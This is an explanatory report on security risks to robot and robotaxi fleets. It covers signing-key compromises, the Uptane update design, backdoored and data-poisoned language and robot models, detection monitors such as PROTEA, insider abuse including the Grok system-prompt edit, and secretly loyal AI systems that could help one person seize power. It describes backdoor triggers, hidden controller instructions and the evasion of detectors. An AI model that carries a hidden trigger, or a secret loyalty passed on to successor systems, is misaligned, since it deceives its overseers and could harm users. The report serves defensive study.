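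A week later, attackers got malicious code into the automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps. They had taken over the account that publishes Axios, a widely used programming library, and Google attributed this to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how the signing process downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios. That process had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app and the coding tool Codex, among other apps.

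OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't stolen the certificate, mainly because of the order of events, but it replaced the certificate anyway. It had configured the process to fetch a component by a movable label instead of the hash of one exact version. It had also set no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age would have given others time to notice the malicious package.

In May 2026 another compromised library, TanStack, put malware on two OpenAI employees' computers, and the malware reached code repositories that contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) acknowledges that the company's signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android were "impacted". OpenAI had been introducing stricter controls since the Axios incident, but these two computers did not have them yet. OpenAI found no malicious software signed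 with its certificates in either incident.

Both times, Apple's *notarisation* gave some protection. Apple issues this second approval after checking an app, and Macs by default block apps without it, so a stolen OpenAI certificate would not have been enough by itself. But the process that ran the malicious Axios code also held the material OpenAI uses to request notarisation, so the same intruder had both approvals partly within reach. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarisations under the old certificate.

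OpenAI also gave Mac users about a month to update before it fully revoked each certificate, because revoking it at once might have blocked legitimate apps. A fleet operator would face a similar problem with a stolen key. Units have to stop trusting it, but they normally receive its replacement through an update, which has to reach them before the old key stops working.

### Separate signers and offline keys

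Uptane is a design for vehicle updates that assumes attackers will eventually get some of the keys. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute released it in 2017. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- *Root* states which keys the other roles may use, and can replace them.
- *Targets* signs the hashes of the software files.
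- *Snapshot* signs a list of the current versions of that information, so that an attacker can't mix old and new parts.
- *Timestamp* regularly signs a short statement of what is current, which lets a vehicle notice when somebody is withholding updates.

Uptane also uses two separate sources of information. The *image repository* lists all the software the company has approved, and people sign its most important records with offline keys, which they keep on devices without a network connection. The *director* specifies which file each vehicle should install. It has to be able to send different vehicles different instructions at any hour, so its keys are online. A vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both sources list the same hash for it.

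An intruder who takes over the director can therefore choose only among files that the company approved. The intruder could still do harm, for example by giving a vehicle programs that don't work together. To install their own software, the intruder also needs the offline keys. One weakness is that some small computers inside a car lack the processing power for the full procedure, so they check only the director's signature and rely on the car's main computer for the other checks.

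A role can also require more than one signature. For example, three managers might each hold one key for approving software, and vehicles would accept a file only if at least two of them had signed it.

| What happens | Can the attacker install false software? | Can the company still update? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker steals one key | No | Yes |
| One manager loses a key | No | Yes, with the other two |
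| Attacker steals two keys | Yes, if they can also deliver it | Yes |
| Two managers lose their keys | No | Not until the root role approves new keys |
| Attacker takes over the distribution server | No | Not while the attacker blocks delivery |
| Attacker corrupts the build before signing | Yes, if two managers sign it | Yes |

If each key has an independent 1-in-100 chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), a vehicle that trusts one key faces a 1-in-100 risk. If the vehicle instead requires two of three keys, the chance that exactly two are stolen is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297, and the chance that all three are stolen is 0.01³ = 0.000001. The total risk is about 1 in 3,400, roughly 34 times lower than with one key.

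Most of that gain disappears if the managers' keys share a weakness, because the keys are then open to a common-cause failure themselves. Suppose the managers all use the same brand of device, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that an attack on it exposes all three keys. The total risk then rises to about 1 in 770, more than four times as high.

Extra signatures would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack by themselves. A manager who signs a hash is approving a file of perhaps several gigabytes, which nobody can read through, and three managers can approve the same corrupted file as easily as one. It would be safer for each manager to build the file separately from the same source code and compare hashes with the others before signing. An attacker would then have to corrupt at least two build servers in exactly the same way. SolarWinds later moved to parallel builds in separate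 environments. Separate builds don't help if the harmful change is in the source code, because every build will include it.

Uptane is well designed for the threat it addresses and makes theft of a single key far less dangerous. But robotaxi companies mostly don't disclose how many people or keys it takes to approve an update, so outsiders can't tell how much of this protection today's fleets have.

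### Two accidents that show the reach of an update

Nobody has publicly documented a hostile update that reached a whole robotaxi fleet. Two accidents give some idea of what such an update might do. Neither was an attack, and in both the company sent its own genuine software.

On 19 July 2024 the US security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that run its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The failure still grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks, because large organisations are CrowdStrike's main customers. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the file made the program look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, without first trying it on a small share of them.

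CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many others crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the correction. People had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. For a fleet, this is the worst part of the case, because a company that can update every unit in a day can repair them as quickly only if the bad update leaves them able to receive another.

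In the other accident, in October 2025, Jeep's manufacturer Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, sent a wireless update to Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Some of them then lost power, including while people were driving them. Stellantis withdrew the update and issued a correction. It could repair the cars through the same wireless channel that had carried the fault, which Fiat Chrysler could not do in 2015.

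The Jeep fault also took time to appear, and some owners installed the update without trouble but lost power later while driving. A car that tested itself right after installation could have reported success, and the company might then have updated more cars. CrowdStrike's fault, by contrast, was obvious within minutes. An attacker would probably prefer a delayed fault like Jeep's, since it can reach the whole fleet before anyone sees the first failure.

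### The warnings of December 2026

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. A real break would let attackers forge signatures on software updates, but The Straits Times pointed out that no company had claimed one.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack that its models had found on lattice-based methods, a newer family of cryptography that hides information in many-dimensional grids of points. The attack does not affect RSA. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers said it was completely impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

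Two official US statements followed on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for classified and military networks, told those networks' owners and suppliers to move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In principle, a quantum computer could quickly factor the large numbers RSA relies on, if anyone built one big and reliable enough. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called new discoveries by AI companies, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat".

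In a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA also said that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). This is compatible with the NSA's advice because the joint statement is about the danger now, while the advice is largely about equipment that will still be running years from now.

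*NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the NSA didn't say which companies or algorithms were involved, or whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any algorithm as broken and leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged. They add that the NSA referred to several companies, so Anthropic's paper may not cover everything that was disclosed. Coverage up to 3 December added no technical details and didn't report that anyone had broken the signatures on vehicle updates.

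### Signature checks that nobody can change

The most important part of the NSA's advice for fleets concerns *firmware*, the basic software built into a device. According to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the agency wants buyers to start with firmware signatures and the hardware root of trust, because a device's owner may never be able to change either.

A *hardware root of trust* is the first link in a chain of checks. When a unit starts, its main chip runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon. This program checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. The chip often stores the public key, or its hash, in fuses that it can't reset. The manufacturer makes the first program and the key unchangeable so that an intruder can't replace the check itself.

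However, the company can't replace it either. An update could add a quantum-resistant check to the later links, but the first link would still accept the old kind of signature. Someone who learned to forge that signature, and could also get a file onto the unit, could replace every later link. Quantum-resistant signatures are also larger. An RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key takes up 256 bytes, while one from the strongest version of ML-DSA, a lattice-based standard, takes up 4,627. An old chip may not have the memory or the code to check one.

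Keenan Skelly, founder of Divergent Labs, told gHale that owners of such equipment can't fix the problem with patches and will have to replace it. Matishak and Martin report that the guidance offers a cheaper stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded, which is to use larger versions of existing methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. That helps only where the hardware accepts longer keys, and it wouldn't withstand a powerful quantum computer for long.

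*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. For federal agencies, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) aims to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Matishak and Martin give 2031 as the deadline for quantum-resistant digital signatures on the most important systems. These rules would cover many military drones, but they don't directly bind a private robotaxi company.

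A fairly conservative choice for new units is a firmware signature that relies only on hashes. The NSA's approved list includes such signatures as well as ML-DSA, one of the two standards in which Anthropic's finding lowered confidence. In the simplest version, the company picks two secret numbers for each binary digit it wants to sign and publishes the hashes of both in advance. It reveals one secret to sign a 0 and the other to sign a 1. The unit hashes the revealed number and checks that the result matches the published hash. A forger would have to work backwards from a hash to the secret behind it, which nobody knows how to do.

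Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets. The approved versions bundle many sets under one public key, and the signer must keep an exact record of which sets it has used. This record-keeping is practical for a company that signs a few updates a week, though it would be awkward for a website that signs thousands of connections a minute.

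Existing units are harder to protect, and how much that matters depends on how long they stay in service. A forged update is useful only while some units still trust the old key, whereas a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them in 15 years. Many of today's robotaxis may be out of service before anyone can forge the signatures on their updates. A warehouse robot or military drone that stays in use for 20 years is at much greater risk.

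## Could the AI model be corrupted before it is deployed?

In experiments, researchers have hidden harmful behaviour in language models and in models that control robots, with little effect on the models' normal work. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a working commercial fleet. If one succeeded, the company would probably sign the corrupted model and deliver it to every unit itself. The signature would be valid because it shows who approved the model, not how the model behaves.

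### Ways to corrupt a model

A model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers it learns during training, and a large one has billions of them. Developers usually train it on a broad collection of data and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set for a particular job.

*Data poisoning* means adding training examples that teach the model something its developers don't want. An attacker can do this without access to the company's computers if the company collects text from the public web or buys recordings from contractors.

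Someone who runs part of the later training can do more, because they choose the training method as well as the examples. This could be an employee or an outside firm that adapts a general model to kitchens or warehouses. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues report in *AdvBDGen* that earlier backdoors added while training a model on people's preferences were either hard to install or easy to detect and remove. They designed one to avoid both problems.

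An attacker who can write to the model file can also change the weights without any training. *BadEdit* (2024) did this to language models, using only about 15 examples to work out which weights to change. The attacker has to make the change before the company signs the file, as in the SolarWinds attack.

An attacker can even corrupt a model's behavior without changing its weights. In *Silent Sabotage* (2026), the attacker sells a robot controller built on somebody else's language model and adds a secret instruction to the text that the model reads before every request. The instruction takes effect after the robot makes a particular sequence of movements. The customer uses the controller over the internet and never sees that text, and checking a signature on the weights would not reveal the change.

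### Why ordinary tests pass

Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error score. To plant a backdoor, an attacker can use two sets of examples and reduce the sum of their errors:

total error = error on ordinary examples + error on examples with the trigger

The corrupted model learns to answer ordinary examples normally and to give the attacker's chosen answer when an example contains the trigger. These two goals hardly conflict, because the trigger separates the two kinds of example, and a model that can learn thousands of tasks can learn one more exception.

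A model corrupted to misbehave only when it meets a trigger will appear to work normally in tests that don't include that trigger. Suppose a company tests its model in a million situations, and the trigger appears by chance in one situation in 100 million (both figures are invented). The chance that the tests include the trigger is about 1 per cent. For a 50 per cent chance, the company would need to test about 69 million situations, and it might still dismiss a single strange failure as a glitch.

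### The Binghamton robot

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University (2025) attacked the kind of household robot that uses a language model as a planner, to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of steps. Many robots may share one large model on a central server, and the team assumed that the attacker couldn't tamper with it. They instead corrupted a small add-on, a set of learned numbers that accompanies each robot's requests and adapts the general model to household work.

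A robot maker might well get such an add-on from a third party. In a university press release that Gadget reprinted as *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models. They may rely on an outside firm with the expertise or computing power.

The team trained corrupted add-ons for seven openly available language models, none with more than about 8 billion weights. When a request contained the made-up word "herical", the planner was supposed to produce three harmful steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. Attack success, measured as the average share of the harmful steps that appeared in the written plans, ranged from 97.3 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the trigger. A plan with two of the three steps therefore counted as two-thirds of a success. On requests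 without a trigger, the plans were free of harmful steps at least 99.4 per cent of the time.

The researchers also ran ordinary plans, without a trigger, in a household simulator called VirtualHome. The six tasks were reading a book, watching TV, turning on a light, petting a cat, relaxing on a sofa and using a computer. Llama 2's average success rate was 68.8 per cent with a clean add-on and 70.7 per cent with a corrupted one. The differences were similarly small for the other models tested. Results on single tasks varied much more. Llama 2's success at using the computer fell from 96.9 to 61.5 per cent, while its success at watching TV rose from 4.7 to 50.8 per cent. A tester with a clean add-on for comparison might have noticed these changes, but changes in both directions look more like normal variation between training runs than like an attack.

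The physical test was a demonstration with a robot arm on a wheeled Segway base, toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. Asked to "serve apple herical", the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. (The press release gives the trigger as "CF", not "herical".) The demonstration shows that a real robot can carry out a corrupted plan, but the team gives no success rate for the physical robot. The Popular Science headline, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, claims much more than a test with a toy knife and a toy hand can show.

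### How much data must an attacker poison?

The Binghamton attacker controlled the add-on's training, but someone who poisons public web pages controls only a tiny part of a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to poison more of it.

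*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random gibberish.

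Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no visible protection. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, as previously assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

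The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The backdoor in the main experiment made models produce gibberish, a narrow behaviour chosen because it is easy to measure and does little harm. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes. In a separate test, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this backdoor weakened as they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that companies normally add later. The study is strong evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but much weaker evidence of how many examples it would take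 to teach a robot a long series of harmful movements.

### Models that turn images into movement

Some newer robots use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *BadVLA* (2025) reports backdoors in OpenVLA, a publicly released model of this type, and tests them on simulated robot-arm tasks. The average attack success rate was 98.3 per cent when the trigger was a block of pixels added to the image, 97.8 per cent when it was a red mug and 96.1 per cent when it was a red stick.

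The score combines how badly the robot does with the trigger and how well it still does without the trigger. In one set of tasks, a clean model succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time with or without the block. The backdoored model succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time without the block and never with it. The attack's score is therefore (1 − 0/96.7) × (95.0/96.7), or 98.2 per cent.

The attack counted as a success if the robot failed at its task; the attacker did not choose what the robot would do instead. The attacker also had to control the training method. When the researchers only mixed poisoned examples into the data, the model failed at every task with or without the trigger, which any test would have revealed.

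*AttackVLA* (2025) reports that making a robot carry out a chosen series of movements is considerably harder than making it fail. The paper presents a backdoor designed to do this, triggered by an image and words together, and tests it in simulation and on physical robots. It argues that a backdoor suits this aim better than a misleading input because training can teach the model a new movement.

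In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* that they had steered simulated robots along chosen paths after poisoning only 1 per cent of the training demonstrations. On four models, their method outperformed every earlier attack they compared it with. But in their attack, the attacker also designs the fine-tuning so that normal training doesn't remove the backdoor. The result therefore doesn't show that an outsider could do the same just by adding a few bad recordings.

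### Can a company find a backdoor?

One approach is to search for the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that this is harder for language models than for image models. Image values vary smoothly, so a program can follow small improvements towards a trigger, but text consists of separate *tokens* (words or parts of words). With about 30,000 possible tokens, there are 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of length *k*. At 1,000 attempts per second, trying every two-token trigger would take about ten days, and every three-token trigger more than 850 years. The searcher also has to recognise the bad behaviour when it appears.

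Newer scanners avoid trying every possible trigger. The scanner in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) looks for traces of poisoned examples that the model has memorised and uses them to reconstruct possible triggers. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that an attack with many triggers spreads out this signal, and they put up to 20 triggers into one model. Their argument seems plausible, but they left testing the attack against such defences to future work.

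Published error rates vary widely with the attack. NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* describes a test in which everyday phrases triggered a backdoor in a text model, and 97 to 100 per cent of the manipulated inputs got past existing defences. In another test, 21 to 85 per cent did. The researchers then built a defence that stopped many more of them, but they were defending against an attack they already knew.

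Robot models show a similar problem. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tested an Isolation Forest, a common program that flags data unlike the rest. It caught 96 to 98 per cent of an earlier attack but only 1 to 18 per cent of new ones. In the new attacks, certain words in the instruction can keep the backdoor inactive even when its physical trigger is present. However, the new backdoors worked only 63 to 71 per cent of the time. A company therefore can't assume that a detector will catch other attacks as well as it caught the one it was tested on.

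A company can instead check what the model proposes before a robot does it, which doesn't require finding the trigger. Members of the Binghamton team built such a check, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model as a judge. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then gives the judge one proposed step at a time while tracking what earlier steps changed. If the judge classifies a step as malicious, the robot stops.

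This should help detect harm that no single step reveals. For example, a robot might pour detergent into a glass, do several other jobs and later empty the glass into a coffee maker. The team inserted 91 harmful behaviours of various kinds into ordinary household plans and tested six judges. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan once. It includes only the three judges that did best with the simpler method.

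| Judge | Harmful plans caught, one reading | Alarms that were right, one reading | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were right, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

PROTEA made these judges worse overall. They caught about as many harmful plans as before but raised more false alarms, for example when a robot merely approached a rubbish bin. It did help the three weaker judges, which caught only 51 to 79 per cent of harmful plans in one reading. For a company that can afford a good judge, the simple method looks like the better choice on this evidence.

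False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. If a check caught 95 per cent of harmful plans and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of harmless ones, and one plan in 10,000 was harmful, it would stop more than 500 harmless plans for each harmful one it caught. (These figures are invented.)

PROTEA's scores come from plans the researchers altered themselves, not from plans written by the backdoored planner in their other paper. In their physical demonstration, a robot carried out a harmful plan by throwing away a box with medicine in it, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often PROTEA would stop a real robot. PROTEA also depends on a judge model that the attacker hasn't corrupted. It can only check written plans, which a model that turns images directly into movement doesn't produce.

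### What stolen weights add

An attacker can also mislead a model without corrupting it, by finding an input that it already handles badly. Every unit that runs the same model is likely to make the same mistake. An attacker who has stolen the model's weights can search for such inputs in private for as long as they like. Otherwise, they have to experiment on a real unit or the company's service, which is slow and may attract attention.

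The weights also make the search much more efficient. Suppose a toy model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker randomly brightens or darkens each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the rest by the same amount. This moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as much, though the picture looks almost the same.

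Real models are more complicated, but an attacker with the weights can calculate which changes matter most in much the same way. On a street, the attacker can't adjust every pixel, and a sticker has to work from different distances and in different light. Misleading text can work too, and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) covers research on placing it where a robot's camera will see it. But Al Nahian and colleagues note that misleading text added to a request often works only for that request, so the attacker has to search again for the next one. A sticker also affects only the units that pass it, so it can't stop a whole fleet at once.

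The usual starting point on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND published in May 2024. They identified 38 ways of attacking a company's weights and proposed five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They concluded that protection against those states would take much more investment over several years.

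Some companies have improved their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection with its Claude Opus 4 model, mainly against criminals and other attackers outside government. For robots, a more important change is that developers now publish capable models. OpenVLA came out two weeks after RAND's report, and *BadVLA* treats full access to such a model as a realistic assumption because these models are public. An attacker doesn't need to steal the weights of a robot that runs a published model, though the public copy may be less useful if the company has fine-tuned its own.

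RAND wrote mainly about companies that keep their most advanced models in data centres. A robotaxi carries its driving model on board, so a thief can try to extract the weights from one car, and the company has to protect thousands of copies in places it doesn't control.

### From poisoned data to physical harm

To harm people through a backdoor, an attacker has to get access to the model's training, plant a backdoor that survives later training, deliver the trigger, and cause an effect that the unit's own limits don't block.

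Attackers can tamper with training data most easily where a company uses public text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text that models take from Wikipedia. Getting false recordings into a robotaxi company's own driving data is probably much harder. The robot experiments mostly give the attacker control of the training, so they are better evidence about a dishonest supplier or employee than about a stranger on the web.

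Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoors withstood further fine-tuning, but training on clean data weakened the English-to-German backdoor. A fleet company that often retrains its model may remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, or may keep building on the same corrupted model for years.

Triggers are harder to deliver in practice than in a laboratory. *FlowHijack* (2026) points out that an attacker can't easily insert an unusual word into someone else's request, and that models which produce movements from images respond less to small changes in wording. It instead used everyday sights, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, in simulation and on a real robot arm. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026), the phrase "robot car" made a small robot turn left whatever the user had asked for. Users may set off such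 triggers by accident, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver them but can't control the timing. To make a whole fleet misbehave at once, an attacker would need a trigger that reaches every unit at the same moment, such as a date or a message from the platform. The robot experiments described here used objects, words and the robot's own positions or movements, which each robot encounters separately.

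The last step has the least evidence. The Binghamton team counted harmful steps in written plans, and *BadVLA* counted failed tasks in a simulator. Neither measured how often a separate safety system would have stopped the robot. An independent emergency brake could stop a backdoored car from driving into a wall, and a force limit could make a robot arm less dangerous. But these safeguards mostly check how a machine moves, so they would not stop a robot from gently putting somebody's medicine in the bin.

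## What can an insider, an owner or a government do with legitimate access?

An *insider* is someone who uses legitimate access to a platform to harm it or its users. Insiders can do most of what the intruders in earlier cases did, without having to break in. They may be employees, contractors or executives. A government can also turn a whole company into an insider by ordering it to act.

Intruders often leave signs the company can detect, such as a password used from an unfamiliar computer or a file with an invalid signature. An insider's order, by contrast, comes from the right account and device, and if it is an update, the company's own equipment signs it with the real key. The log shows an authorised person doing something their job allows. To spot the abuse, the company has to judge whether the order makes sense, which is much harder to automate than checking a signature. For example,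 an order to stop 500 robotaxis could be sabotage or a sensible response to a flood.

### Employees

One of the closest cases to a fleet attack by an employee happened in 2010. A car dealer in Austin, Texas, fitted the cars it sold on credit with a device that let staff stop them from starting if the buyer missed payments. Police said that a man the dealer had laid off used a colleague's account to disable cars and set off their horns. He no longer had access of his own, but he knew the system. More than 100 customers had trouble before the dealer worked out the cause.

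In May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A *system prompt* is the instructions that the company places before every conversation, so one edit affects every user. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the change was made at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem ended within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

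xAI called the change unauthorised. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes its statement, which acknowledges that somebody had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised three new controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

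The company did not name the person responsible, although the second promise suggests an employee. Heise online points out that the company also didn't explain how that person got such broad access or why nobody there noticed at first. The Decoder reports that xAI made a similar claim in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier change. Two such incidents in about three months suggest that the company's rules required a review but its system didn't enforce it.

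Publishing the prompts was a good idea, but readers can't tell whether Grok is using the published text. A prompt also explains only part of a model's behaviour. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) reports xAI's explanation that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the published prompt would not have revealed it.

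A robotaxi company's map limits and weather restrictions work much like a system prompt, because one edit applies to the whole fleet. The Grok change was easy to spot because the answers were absurd, but if an employee slightly raised the permitted speed on a few wet roads, the change might go unnoticed for much longer.

### Contractors

Contractors' staff use the company's tools, but another firm hires, pays and supervises them. At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of its remote assistants, who can advise a car but not drive it, work in the Philippines. Senator Markey objected that "having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). He worried about out-of-date information, foreign licensing standards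 and "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities".

Peña replied that nobody could hack into a Waymo car and drive it remotely. That answer covers an outsider taking control of the car, but not a dishonest assistant who has already logged in. SecureWorld notes that it also didn't address how well Waymo protects the assistants' advice. Peña couldn't say how many of the assistants were abroad, and Markey found it "very curious" that somebody running the program didn't know.

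Waymo's written reply of 17 February, in the set of letters that opens with Interiano, was much more specific. Half of its assistants work in the Philippines for vendor companies. These assistants need a valid Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. They also take drug tests and retrain every six months. Waymo reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with police, for a team in the United States. It bans personal devices from the assistants' workrooms and logs every exchange with a car.

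Most of these requirements, such as a driving licence, test competence and are of little use in predicting whether somebody would take a bribe, though Waymo also runs criminal background checks. Bribery is a realistic worry. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' data.

Waymo's limits on what each assistant's account can open probably do more for security, and the assistants can't access the systems that enforce those limits. Waymo's system also assigns the requests, so assistants can't easily choose a victim. Even if criminals bribed the whole Philippine shift of about 35 people, those assistants could mislead only the cars that had asked for help, and the cars could still reject unsafe advice. But the assistants could leave some cars blocking a road or misuse what they saw through the cameras.

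Companies can choose not to use overseas assistants. Aurora and May Mobility keep all of theirs in the United States, which makes background checks and prosecution easier. But an American engineer who can change the driving software could do far more damage than a contractor in Manila who can only give a car guidance when it needs help. Markey was right to ask how many assistants were abroad, but he would have learned more about the risk by asking who can send software updates.

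### Executives

An executive can control the platform without operating it, because the staff who run it follow the executive's orders. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown during a war. ARISE News' *Reuters: Musk Ordered Starlink Shutdown* summarizes the investigation.

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops trying to retake territory from Russia relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk, who runs SpaceX, told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. "We have to do this," Nicolls reportedly told his colleagues, and they deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones were disconnected and artillery units lost coordination. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian forces in the town of Beryslav failed as a result.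 Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson.

A SpaceX spokesperson said the report was inaccurate but didn't identify an error. Musk and Nicolls did not respond to Reuters. Musk had written on X in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) summarises the same investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

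Reuters' account is fairly credible because several people inside the company described the order and others on the Ukrainian side described the blackout. But the sources are anonymous, and no written order has surfaced. Musk has acknowledged that, in a separate decision in 2022, he refused to turn on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack.

The troops lost their connection whether Musk was abusing his authority or just using it, but the shutdown was a compromise only if he was abusing it. Several employees knew about the order and could have refused it. They carried it out, although it stunned some of them, according to one source.

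Musk also runs Tesla, which is developing robotaxis and a humanoid robot called Optimus. On 22 October 2025 he asked shareholders to approve a pay plan that would give him up to $1 trillion in stock if Tesla met its targets. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan could raise his stake from 13 per cent to nearly 29 per cent. He said his biggest concern was that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then be ousted, according to Electrek's *Elon says quiet part out loud* (2025). He wanted "not control but a strong influence" over the robots. Shareholders approved the plan two weeks later.

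Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) quotes Musk as wanting influence, but "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". Electrek's headline, that he needs the money to "control a robot army", omits this limit. He was talking about votes at shareholder meetings, not a private command channel to the robots. Those votes help decide who sits on the board, and the board decides who runs the company and its platform. If they make a chief executive harder to remove, they also make it harder to prevent a bad order.

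### Could AI systems be secretly loyal to one person?

Even a powerful executive depends on employees who might refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit and help one person or a small group seize power over a country. One route they describe uses models with *secret loyalties*. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests and hidden this from the people who use and oversee it.

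Their argument about secret loyalties depends on roughly four premises:

1. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and enough refusals can stop it.
2. AI systems will become able to do much of those people's work, and governments and armed forces will let them do it.
3. Somebody with enough control over training could make these systems loyal to one person without being caught.
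4. When AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, secretly loyal systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including military ones.

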